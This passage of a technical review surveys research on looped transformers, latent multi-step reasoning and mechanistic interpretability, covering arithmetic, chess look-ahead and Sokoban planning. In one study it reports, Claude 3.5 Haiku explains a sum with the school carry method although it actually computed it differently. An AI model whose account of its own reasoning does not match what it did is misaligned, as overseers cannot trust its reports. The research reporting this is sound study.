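The same solution explains the failure, because the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step, and training doesn't lead them to store facts that were never used that way. When Wang and colleagues instead had models compare two entities, for example by judging which of two people is older, ordinary transformers succeeded even with facts that had never been part of a comparison. The model can look up both ages at the same time, so it needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers.

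To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so the model ran a four-layer block twice and its effective depth stayed at eight. The model began to answer questions about the other 5%, though much later than it learned new combinations of familiar facts.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on a dataset of the same size and design. A four-layer block run once never learned to combine the held-out facts, and neither did an eight-layer network without shared weights. The same block learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data when run twice, and after about 2,000 when run four times. Training with four loops also took fewer hours than with two, even though each update required more computation.

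This comparison gives unusually clear evidence for sharing weights, because the eight-layer network and the block run twice have the same depth and computation, yet the looped block does better with fewer parameters. Sharing weights lets the model consult the same store of facts at either step, much as a person who knows two facts can use either one first. Sharing made this general solution possible, but the looped models memorised the training questions first and learned it only after thousands of repetitions.

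### Following longer chains

Kohli and colleagues then tested whether a network that has learned to follow short chains can follow longer ones. They used a smaller world, with 200 entities and ten relations, and chains of up to 40 facts. The networks had no position codes or input injection, and the number of loops didn't depend on the length of the chain. Some networks were trained with a fixed number of loops, from one to eight, and others with a number that varied randomly between two and eight from batch to batch.

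Training started with chains of two facts and added chains of three once the network got 95% of new two-fact chains right, and so on. If a network got stuck at a given length, training stopped.

Such a test can easily mislead, as it did with an earlier version of the dataset. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts appeared to handle chains of 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced internal states with those from other examples (activation patching), they found that the answer to a 60-fact question depended mostly on its last few relations. Several entities in that dataset could lead to the same next one, just as many people share an employer and many employers share a city. After enough steps, the starting point hardly matters, and the network can guess the answer from the end of the chain.

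In the corrected version, each relation rearranges the entities, so it never maps two entities to the same one, and every step affects the answer. The task then resembles following one card through a series of rearrangements of a 200-card deck.

| Loops in training | Longest chain mastered in training | Longest chain reached with extra loops | The same, after training on at most 12 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
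| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Varying from 2 to 8 | over 19 | over 24 | 19 |

The third column does not compare the networks fairly, because those that mastered longer chains also went on to train on them. The last column removes this difference, and there varying the number of loops gives no advantage over always using eight. Varying the number therefore helps by getting the network to master longer chains in the first place.

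All the networks struggled with chains longer than those in training unless they could run more loops than in training. Extra loops helped only networks trained with more than four loops. So these networks had learned a step that still worked when repeated more often, much as in the maze experiments, but had not learned to follow longer chains with the same amount of computation.

With six, seven and eight loops of four layers, the networks mastered chains of 13, 16 and 16 facts, or about two layers per fact. One would expect this if a network followed the chain one fact at a time instead of combining neighbouring relations in pairs. But the figures cover too small a range to rule out other methods.

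Training also progressed as if the network had learned a rule. The network with varying loops took over 1.3 million updates to master chains of four facts, then relatively few more to reach chains of 19. One network that had mastered chains of 20 could be trained to over 90% accuracy on chains of 21 in as few as 50 further updates.

### When more loops stop helping

Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer after each loop. On chains of every length, the gap grew, peaked and then shrank, a pattern called overthinking. For the network trained with varying numbers of loops, accuracy on longer chains stopped improving after about 15 loops. These results suggest that the networks had not learned an exact rule, which should solve a chain of any length given enough loops.

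Longer chains had lower peaks, so there was less room for error before a wrong answer overtook the right one. Varying the number of loops in training made the gap shrink much more slowly. Input injection largely cured overthinking in the maze networks but did not cure it here, possibly because it supplies only the question. The network also needs the facts, which are in the weights, and its current place in the chain, which is only in the hidden state.

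A looped network also needs a rule for when to stop. Kohli and colleagues first stopped it when its predictions barely changed from one loop to the next, but this often ended the process too early, while the predictions were still uncertain. Requiring the predictions to be both steady and confident worked better, and the number of loops then matched the length of the chain more closely. The network therefore doesn't need to be given the number of steps in advance, at least for chains it can handle.

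### Other explanations for the gains

These experiments differ in how much they let the loop take the credit.

| Experiment | Loops in training | Position codes | Order of training | Untied control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Fixed for each task | Several kinds compared | Mixed depths | No untied transformer |
| Fan and colleagues | Matched to length | None | Short to long | As deep as 20 loops |
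| Kohli and colleagues, new combinations | Fixed | Absolute | Mixed | Equal depth |
| Kohli and colleagues, longer chains | Fixed or varying | None | Short to long | 8, 16 and 24 layers |

The 8-, 16- and 24-layer controls have the same depth as looped networks with two, four and six loops. They also meet Gao and colleagues' requirement that looped models be compared with models given equal training compute. The controls mastered longer chains than a four-layer network did, but shorter ones than the looped networks of the same depth, and they did not extrapolate. The difference within the training range is good evidence that sharing weights helps. The difference beyond that range is weaker evidence, because an untied network can't run extra layers, and because the controls got stuck earlier and so never trained on the longer chains that the looped networks did.

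Starting with short problems may itself encourage a network to learn a repeated step, since each new length requires a little more of what the network already does. Fan and colleagues used this order for their controls too, so it can't fully explain why the looped networks did better in that study. Neither study tests how much of the looped networks' success depends on this order.

Results also vary from run to run. Kohli and colleagues normally set some of the weights to zero before training, so that each loop at first leaves its input unchanged. They also trained five copies of the five-loop network from ordinary random weights. One copy gained nothing from extra loops, one gained steadily, and the other three gained to varying degrees and then got worse with further loops. When some weights started at zero, the main trends held in both sets of runs they report.

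*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* likewise finds large differences between runs of the same looped design on inputs outside the training range. It reports that varying the number of loops during training reduces these differences, and that the loop count affects which computation a network learns. Since networks with the same design learn different algorithms, looping a block evidently doesn't determine the algorithm by itself.

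### Longer inputs without loops over depth

The most serious objection to crediting recurrence is that ordinary transformers can also learn to handle longer inputs. Fan and colleagues review much of this work. Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed that standard transformers can generalise to longer inputs on three tasks that have a RASP-L program: counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols. Other researchers have extended the range of input lengths on further tasks with better position codes, such as codes that are randomised in training so that longer inputs are less unfamiliar.

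The format of the data also matters. To add two numbers, a model has to match up digits with the same place value, which gets harder as the numbers grow. "Index hints" put the same label before both digits of a pair, as in "a4 b2 + a3 b5", so that the model can look for the other "a" instead of working out a position. Writing the answer backwards also helps. 998 + 1 starts with 9 but 999 + 1 starts with 1, so a model that writes the leftmost digit first must already have worked out every carry. A model that starts on the right needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one.

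If such changes are enough, the looped transformers may have done better because the models they were compared with lacked them. Fan and colleagues' comparisons don't rule this out. They used no special position codes, which were left to future work, and their addition task kept the answer in its usual order. Csordás and colleagues' results support this possibility, because their shared-weight transformers also failed until they had a better way to find the right position.

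However, like matched loop counts, index hints and custom position codes depend on the experimenter knowing how the task works. A transformer that writes a sum backwards, one digit at a time, also reruns its whole stack for every digit, following the column-by-column method taught in schools. Its success is evidence that loops over depth are unnecessary, but not that repeating a circuit has no value.

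Comparing looped and non-looped transformers is more informative when both have good position codes. According to Fan and colleagues, Sean McLeish and colleagues made this comparison for arithmetic and found that sharing weights across layers, at a fixed depth, still improved generalisation. Changing the number of loops to suit the problem did not help, which Fan and colleagues attribute to training that never matched the number of loops to the problem.

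## What trained networks compute in a single pass

Researchers examine and change a network's internal states to find out whether it uses a parallel or step-by-step method. Most of this work is on networks without loops, which serve as the comparison for looped ones.

### Shortcuts through a sequence of steps

An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time, such as one that tracks a running parity or the order of five cards. A transformer could simulate an automaton on 100 symbols by using one layer per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a shortcut can be exactly correct for every input.

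Suppose a walker moves along a row of four cells, and a move into a wall has no effect. The walker starts in cell 2 and moves right, right, right, left, left, which takes it to cells 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Adding up all the moves would give cell 3, which is wrong because the third move had no effect. But three consecutive moves right always end in cell 4, wherever the walker started. A network can therefore start from cell 4 and add up only the later moves, which gives 4 − 2 = 2.

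In general, the network has to find the walker's latest contact with a wall and add up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers of a slightly modified transformer can do this, however long the row or the list of moves. In trained networks, they found attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that pick out the nearest contact with each wall. This matches part of their proof, though they don't claim the networks follow all of it.

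"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. Training used at most a million strings, far too few for a network to memorise the answer to every possible string. Networks needed more layers when the order of the symbols affected the result. Training was unstable, so these best runs show what a transformer can learn rather than what it usually learns.

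The same networks did worse on strings unlike those in training. In the parity task, each training bit had a 50% chance of being 1, so a string of 100 bits would nearly always have between 35 and 65 ones, and a million strings would almost certainly include none with 80. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half. Liu and colleagues think the networks count the ones and then convert the count to even or odd, which they can learn to do only for counts that occur in training. A network that flips a switch at each 1 doesn't have this weakness, and an LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect.

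Longer strings caused failures too. Randomly shifting the position codes during training reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. Transformers that learned to write out each intermediate state, with attention biased towards recent text, stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings.

As in Delétang and colleagues' experiments, the comparison with an LSTM doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing. Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating it with their rearrangement tasks. Transformers of standard depth learned to combine stretches of the list in parallel, while looped transformers worked through the list in order.

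### Adding 36 and 59

Language models also use parallel methods for arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million "features" to build a more readable replacement for its feed-forward layers. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested the main connections by changing the original model's internal states.

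For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the sum as about 92. In parallel, another group uses a memorised fact about final digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they favour 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced pathways corresponds to carrying a 1 into the tens column. A method like this gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89, for example, would lead to 85 instead of 95.

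When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But it had computed the answer with the same parallel features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic in a different way, so its explanation need not match its computation.

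The parts of this method are quite general. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four openly available models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, are enough to produce most of that model's correct answers.

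Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of these neurons as implementing simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

To check that the model relies on these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The model's errors seem to come from this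 weak support, whereas a person might make a mistake at a particular step, such as forgetting to carry.

These models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the column method requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which may not be the best way to divide up what the neurons do. A collection of simple rules can still form a reliable method. Claude uses such rules to estimate a sum and to find its final digit, and the two results together determine the sum whenever the estimate is close enough.

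### Retrieving one fact and then another

Some questions involve a step that depends on the result of an earlier one. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first retrieve Texas and then Austin. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a direct route and a two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, at least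 in this example.

Lindsey and colleagues chose such examples from their successes, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So the example shows that a single pass can contain two ordered steps, but not how often this happens.

The second step can fail even when the middle entity can be decoded. Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens to their eight-layer network without shared weights and could decode the middle entity even for the facts that the network never learned to combine. The network failed only at the second step, because its later layers had no copy of the second fact.

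*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar limitation in larger models, including GPT-4o. The researchers trained the models on invented facts so that the models couldn't have already seen the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything first, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. This may be because a real fact, having appeared in many contexts during training, is available at more than one depth in the network.

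### Looking ahead in chess

The most detailed evidence for ordered computation in one pass comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's search through possible continuations turned off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a sequence position. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't.

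In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its hidden state should contain information about h4 before it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the state at one square with the state from a slightly altered board (activation patching) and by cutting connections between squares.

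The effect is the change in the log odds of the correct first move. If the network initially gives this move a 50% chance, a fall of 1.88 lowers that to 13%, and a fall of 1.5 lowers it to 18%. In the table, "third move" means the player's next move after the opponent's reply, such as the rook move to h4.

| Intervention | Fall in log odds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state at the third move's destination, in layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most important of 61 other squares |
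| Remove one attention weight, linking the destinations of the first and third moves | Over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | Much smaller when removing the head's other 4,095 weights |
| Block information leaving the third move's destination, in heads for that type of piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect in heads for other pieces |

A small additional network (a probe) could also predict the third move's destination from the hidden state with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the chess network had random weights. The interventions show that this information affects the choice of the first move.

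Information about the third move's destination matters most in the middle layers, and information about the first move's destination matters most in later layers. This isn't quite the order in which a person would imagine the moves. One attention head carries information back from the third move to the first.

The network also has many attention heads that do nearly the same thing. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend to squares a knight could reach, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. An untied network can evidently learn a similar operation at many depths when it is useful there. The designers made this easier by including in each square's position code a list of the squares that pieces could reach from it.

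*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends these findings to board states up to seven moves ahead and presents evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play. The look-ahead varies greatly between positions. Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Leela's training may also favour it, since the network learns to predict which moves an explicit search will prefer.

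Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to read the network's top-ranked move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead still worked normally.

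In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the hidden state to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So the pass contains both a procedure that calculates ahead and a general preference for safe moves, which can override the correct answer after the procedure has found it.

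### How much models can do without writing

Unwritten reasoning is difficult to measure with questions about real facts because a model may produce the right answer without taking the steps. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the United States because it is a common answer or because the country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

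Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more recent models on chains of familiar facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did worse than Opus 4. Some models can therefore do two or three steps without writing them out, but far from reliably.

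Redwood Research has also estimated the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Redwood Research first applied this measure to maths problems, but the human times are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated them.

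Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. METR's original study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research concludes that most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in a single pass.

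Even so, models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning, so older failures at unwritten reasoning are a poor guide to current models. But horizons are measured by the time a person needs for a task, which can differ from the number of steps a model takes internally. For example, a model that adds by combining a rough estimate with the final digit avoids the carrying that takes a person time. Longer horizons could therefore come from better parallel methods, longer chains of steps or, as Redwood Research acknowledges, partly from recall. Using any of these scores as evidence about ordinary transformers also assumes that the models don't contain loops.

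Single-pass networks thus seem biased towards parallel and often approximate methods, but an untied network can also carry out ordered steps if training stores the knowledge for each step at the right depth. This happened for piece movements in Leela but not for the uncombined facts in Kohli and colleagues' experiment. Ordered steps in a looped network are therefore evidence of the loop's influence only if comparable untied networks tend not to learn them.

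## What looped networks compute on each pass

If a looped network followed the five cards as a person does, loop 1 would apply the first instruction, loop 2 the second, and so on. Sharing weights doesn't require this, and a loop could instead carry out several steps at once or do different work each time. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring accuracy on long inputs, so they check which results are ready after each loop and what happens when they change the state partway through.

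### A boundary that moves through the list

Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers to give the arrangement after each instruction in a list of rearrangements. They could then see, loop by loop, which of these results were already right and when each stopped changing. The number of loops needed to finish a list would grow with the logarithm of its length under the pairwise method, but in proportion to its length under a step-by-step method. To check this measure, they trained a parity network that received one new bit per loop and so had to work in order, and the number of loops it needed rose by exactly one per bit.

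In every network that learned rearrangements of four items (S4) or the A5 rearrangements of five, the correct answers formed an unbroken stretch from the start of the list. Each loop extended that stretch by about the same number of positions, v, which depended on the training:

$$v \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ is the number of loops that training allows for a list of $n_{\text{train}}$ items. A network that gets 16 loops for 32 items has to average two items per loop. After loop 1 it has the first two running results right, after loop 2 the first four, and after loop 16 all 32. Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. For S4, with training lists of up to 32 items, they found:

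| Loops allowed for n items | Speed required | Speed measured | Share of a 64-item list solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0% |

For the last column, the networks could use 2.5 times their usual number of loops. A network with a speed of two items per loop should finish 64 items in 32 loops, but its longest unbroken run of correct answers covered only about a fifth of the list. So a network can apply an orderly method at a steady speed and still fail to extend it to twice the training length.

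The law has limits. On A5, networks that needed a speed of four reached only about 2.5, and on parity the speed never fell below about one, no matter how many loops were available. Zhang and colleagues also say they have shown only that training doesn't find faster solutions, not that it avoids them.

Running more loops than in training can improve accuracy even on lists of the same length. One group of S4 networks, trained with about eight loops for 32 items, got 69% of positions right with eight loops, 97% with 16, and only 78% with 48. These networks processed about two items per loop, so 32 items should take 16 loops. Dividing the list's length by the network's speed therefore gives a simple rule for when to stop.

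Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that later results depend on earlier ones. When they replaced the state at one position with a state from another input, the change never affected earlier positions, and it spread to later positions only if the network had not yet solved them.

In most of the networks tested, the replaced result itself stayed wrong at least 95% of the time, as it would for a person following the cards. One A5 network restored the correct result almost every time, as the maze and prefix-sum networks of Bansal and colleagues did.

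### How much the shared weights explain

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights shifts training from a parallel method to a serial one. They observed the serial method directly. They measured only the accuracy of their untied networks, not how those networks worked, so for the parallel method they rely on Liu and colleagues' work on shortcuts in single-pass transformers.

The accuracy results are mixed. All the networks in this comparison had an effective depth of 12, and the scores are the share of correct positions in lists of 64 items.

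| Task | Fully shared | Untied, same width | Untied, same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 21% | 26% | 15% |
| A5 | 10% | 15% | 5% |

The untied networks did slightly better than the looped ones at the same width, but worse with the same number of parameters. In the parameter-matched comparison, every network with three or more separate sets of weights failed to learn the A5 task. But an untied network must be much narrower to match the looped network's parameter count, so this comparison changes the width as well as the weight sharing. Neither comparison shows which method the untied networks used.

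The training may also have encouraged the networks to work in order. It scored every running result, so the networks learned from the intermediate answers as well as the last one. On A5, it scored only the first few positions at first and gradually added later ones. That schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the S4 networks worked from left to right without it. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the networks didn't use the pairwise method because they lacked position codes, but the networks still used the serial method when codes were added.

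Even with shared weights, training often failed to find the method. Only 8 of 22 A5 networks trained from scratch learned to handle long lists, and the rest never got past the second position. When Zhang and colleagues started from a network that had already succeeded and changed the number of loops allowed, all four attempts worked, and the speed changed from one position per loop to two. Training has more trouble finding the method than changing its speed afterward.

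Forcing the networks to work in order didn't help. Networks that received one item per loop learned parity but failed on every rearrangement task, even when training scored their answers after each loop.

### What late loops can't show

Skipping a loop, or comparing its activity with that of the next loop, can show whether the loop matters only until the state reaches a fixed point. After that, both tests give the same results whether the network reached its answer over ten steps or in the first loop.

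Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on parity and on adding one to a binary number. All reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from zero to 100%. In the 50 networks with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single loop never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The test therefore couldn't distinguish the networks that had learned a general method from those that hadn't.

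Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a 32-item list each network had solved after its usual number of loops. This predicted accuracy on lists of 64 and 128 items better than Anil and colleagues' path-independence score did. In three groups of 16 networks, its rank correlations with accuracy were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58, compared with 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21 for the score. The score did better in Anil and colleagues' own comparison, which included different depths and training methods, whereas the networks within each of Zhang and colleagues' groups differed only in their random starting point.

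### Two methods for the same chain of facts

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Jia Liang, Xi Jin and Liangming Pan trained networks to find the entity reached by following a series of up to 11 relations from a given starting entity. They scored only the final entity during training, so the networks had no help with intermediate answers. The researchers compared Fan and colleagues' design, which uses input injection and matches the number of loops to the input's length, with Kohli and colleagues' design, which does neither. Both used a three-layer block.

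The Fan-style network keeps its current entity at the marker that ends the input. In each loop, attention moves to the next relation and the network applies that relation to the current entity. The logit lens recovered the right entity at the marker after each relation, even on inputs longer than any in training. When Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with one from another chain, the network applied the original chain's next relation to the other chain's entity. This is close to how a person would follow the cards, with one current result and one instruction per loop.

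The Kohli-style network spreads its results along the input. The entity reached after the fifth relation appears at that relation's position, the next entity at the next position, and so on, advancing one or two positions per loop. In a 14-relation chain, swapping in a different entity at position 5 changed the final answer to match the swap in 73% of cases. A swap at position 12, beyond the training range, changed the next entity to match in 56%.

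So two looped networks can solve the same task in different ways, even though both reuse a rule and produce the intermediate results in order. The designs also differ in normalisation and in which positions attention can use, so the comparison doesn't show which feature leads to which method.

### When a correct result stops being usable

A network can lose the ability to use an intermediate result that is still readable from its state. In the Kohli-style network, Liang and colleagues compared the state for the second entity when it first appeared and after several more loops. They could still decode the entity from the later state in 97% of cases. But when they supplied the later state for the next step, the correct next entity scored only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the early state. Adding one fixed vector to the later state raised the score to 0.698.

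The Fan-style network has a similar signal that marks each relation as waiting or already used. On inputs of 20 symbols, Liang and colleagues gave the relation at position 14 the state it would have two loops later. The network then skipped it, and accuracy at that step fell from 94% to 9%. Adding a vector they had estimated from earlier positions restored accuracy to 94%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The signal works at positions beyond the training range, which helps explain how the network handles longer chains.

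Both networks eventually fail because these states deteriorate. On inputs of 30 symbols, the Fan-style network took the right next step only 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the end marker with the state from the same chain cut to 20 symbols, accuracy rose to 84%. The extra symbols had evidently damaged the running result, even at steps the network could handle in a shorter chain. The signal for unused relations also faded with distance, to about a third of its usual strength by position 23. In the Kohli-style network, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16.

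Liang and colleagues found little sign that either network corrects its mistakes. If $h_k$ is the chance of a first error at step k, the chance of getting K steps right is

$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-h_k)$$

With a constant error rate of 2% per step, a network would complete 80% of 11-step chains without a mistake but only 55% of 30-step chains. If the error rate rises along the chain, as it seems to here, the share of correct chains falls faster. People also make more mistakes on longer sums, so a falling score doesn't by itself show that a network lacks a step-by-step rule.

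### Right answers without the intended steps

Liang and colleagues also gave the networks a chain of arithmetic. At each step, the network multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number m:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod m$$

With m = 50, the Fan-style network gave correct answers on chains longer than those in training. But the logit lens recovered most of the earlier numbers only weakly, and the sequence became clear mainly near the end.

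If the next two inputs are 10 and 5, a current number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6. Since 50s leaves no remainder, the result is 6 whatever s was, so the network can discard everything before those two steps and still answer correctly. The early version of Kohli and colleagues' dataset had the same weakness.

When m is prime, only an input of zero can erase the earlier numbers in this way. The Fan-style network extended to longer chains for all five non-prime values of m, but for only one of the three primes tested, 11. The network's intermediate numbers were much easier to decode with m = 11. So the network often generalised best to longer chains on the tasks where it least needed to follow the steps.

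These results show that success on longer chains isn't enough to establish that the network follows a faithful sequence of steps. The network may still have computed a number that the logit lens fails to decode, because the lens can miss information that is in a different form from the final answer.

### One block, different work on different loops

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used an even simpler chain. Each input shows ten points, each with an arrow to its successor, and the network has to find the point eight arrows from the start. Training scored only the final answer, after either six or eight loops of the same two-layer block.

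Within a single eight-loop network, some walks advanced by about one arrow per loop and others by about two. The six-loop networks advanced irregularly. Once a walk reached the answer, the network usually stayed there for any remaining loops. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that each of their networks advanced at a nearly constant speed. Their training may explain the difference, because it scored every running result and so pushed the network toward treating each step alike.

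Wu and colleagues then showed that the state entering a loop can determine what the loop does. They froze a six-loop network and trained simple linear maps to adjust the state before one extra loop. The maps treat each position separately, so they can't look up an arrow themselves. With the same loop weights, the extra loop moved one arrow forward in 99.6% of cases after one map and two arrows forward in 98.2% after another.

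Much of this choice depends on attention. When Wu and colleagues copied the attention weights from two-arrow runs into one-arrow runs, the share of two-arrow answers rose from 0.1% to 66%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-arrow answers from 0.5% to 79%.

The networks could choose a step, but they did not have a reliable procedure. Applying the one-arrow map before three successive loops gave the right point 56% of the time. Following one arrow and then two should lead to the same point as following two and then one, but accuracy was 65% in one order and 75% in the other.

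Whether an extra loop performed an extra step depended on how the network was trained. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop networks. The networks in each pair were identical, except that one was also trained to give the right point after every loop. On an extra loop after the eighth, the networks trained on every step followed another arrow, while those trained only on the final answer stayed where they were. Linear maps could make the step-trained networks advance one arrow in 100% of cases but two arrows in only 13%. For the networks trained only on the final answer, the figures were 67% and 51%. The shared weights allowed both behaviours, and training on every step produced the one that looks more like explicit reasoning.

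Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Ouro, a looped language model, after training it to delete pairs of opposite words from a list in order. When trained on every step, Ouro made one deletion per loop. When trained on the final answer, it could identify any of the first four deletions by its third loop.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The tasks so far have a known sequence of steps, but Sokoban doesn't. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play it from rewards alone, without giving it the rules or a search program. The network has a stack of three convolutional layers with memory. It runs this stack three times before each move and carries its state over to the next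 move.

A recurrent network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. On harder levels, making it wait for up to ten turns before its first move, with the board unchanged, raised the share it solved by about 5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training, then grows on the hardest levels and shrinks on medium ones.

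In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined what the network does with the extra time. They trained simple linear probes to predict, from the hidden state at one square, whether a box will leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate over 15 extra passes through the network while it waited.

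Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the hidden state to mark the short route as unused and the long one as chosen. At the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along a long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

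*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the rule that builds these routes to the weights, and found that particular entries of the hidden state represent pushes in particular directions. If the plan has a box moving right from one square, the shared weights extend the route to the next square on the right. Other weights extend the route backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route until it disappears and another can replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

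To test whether the network depends on these entries, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the entries carried from one move to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% when they did the same to the remaining entries. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times stronger. The network could then solve a level of 40×40 squares, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels.

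This is perhaps the clearest known case of a rule that a network learned and reuses on every pass. The network extends many routes at once, from both ends, rather than working through the game in the order of play. A person imagining the same solution would probably follow one box at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network an example of the learned optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. They have explained only part of it, and found no clear role for 21 of the 96 channels (groups of entries) they examined.

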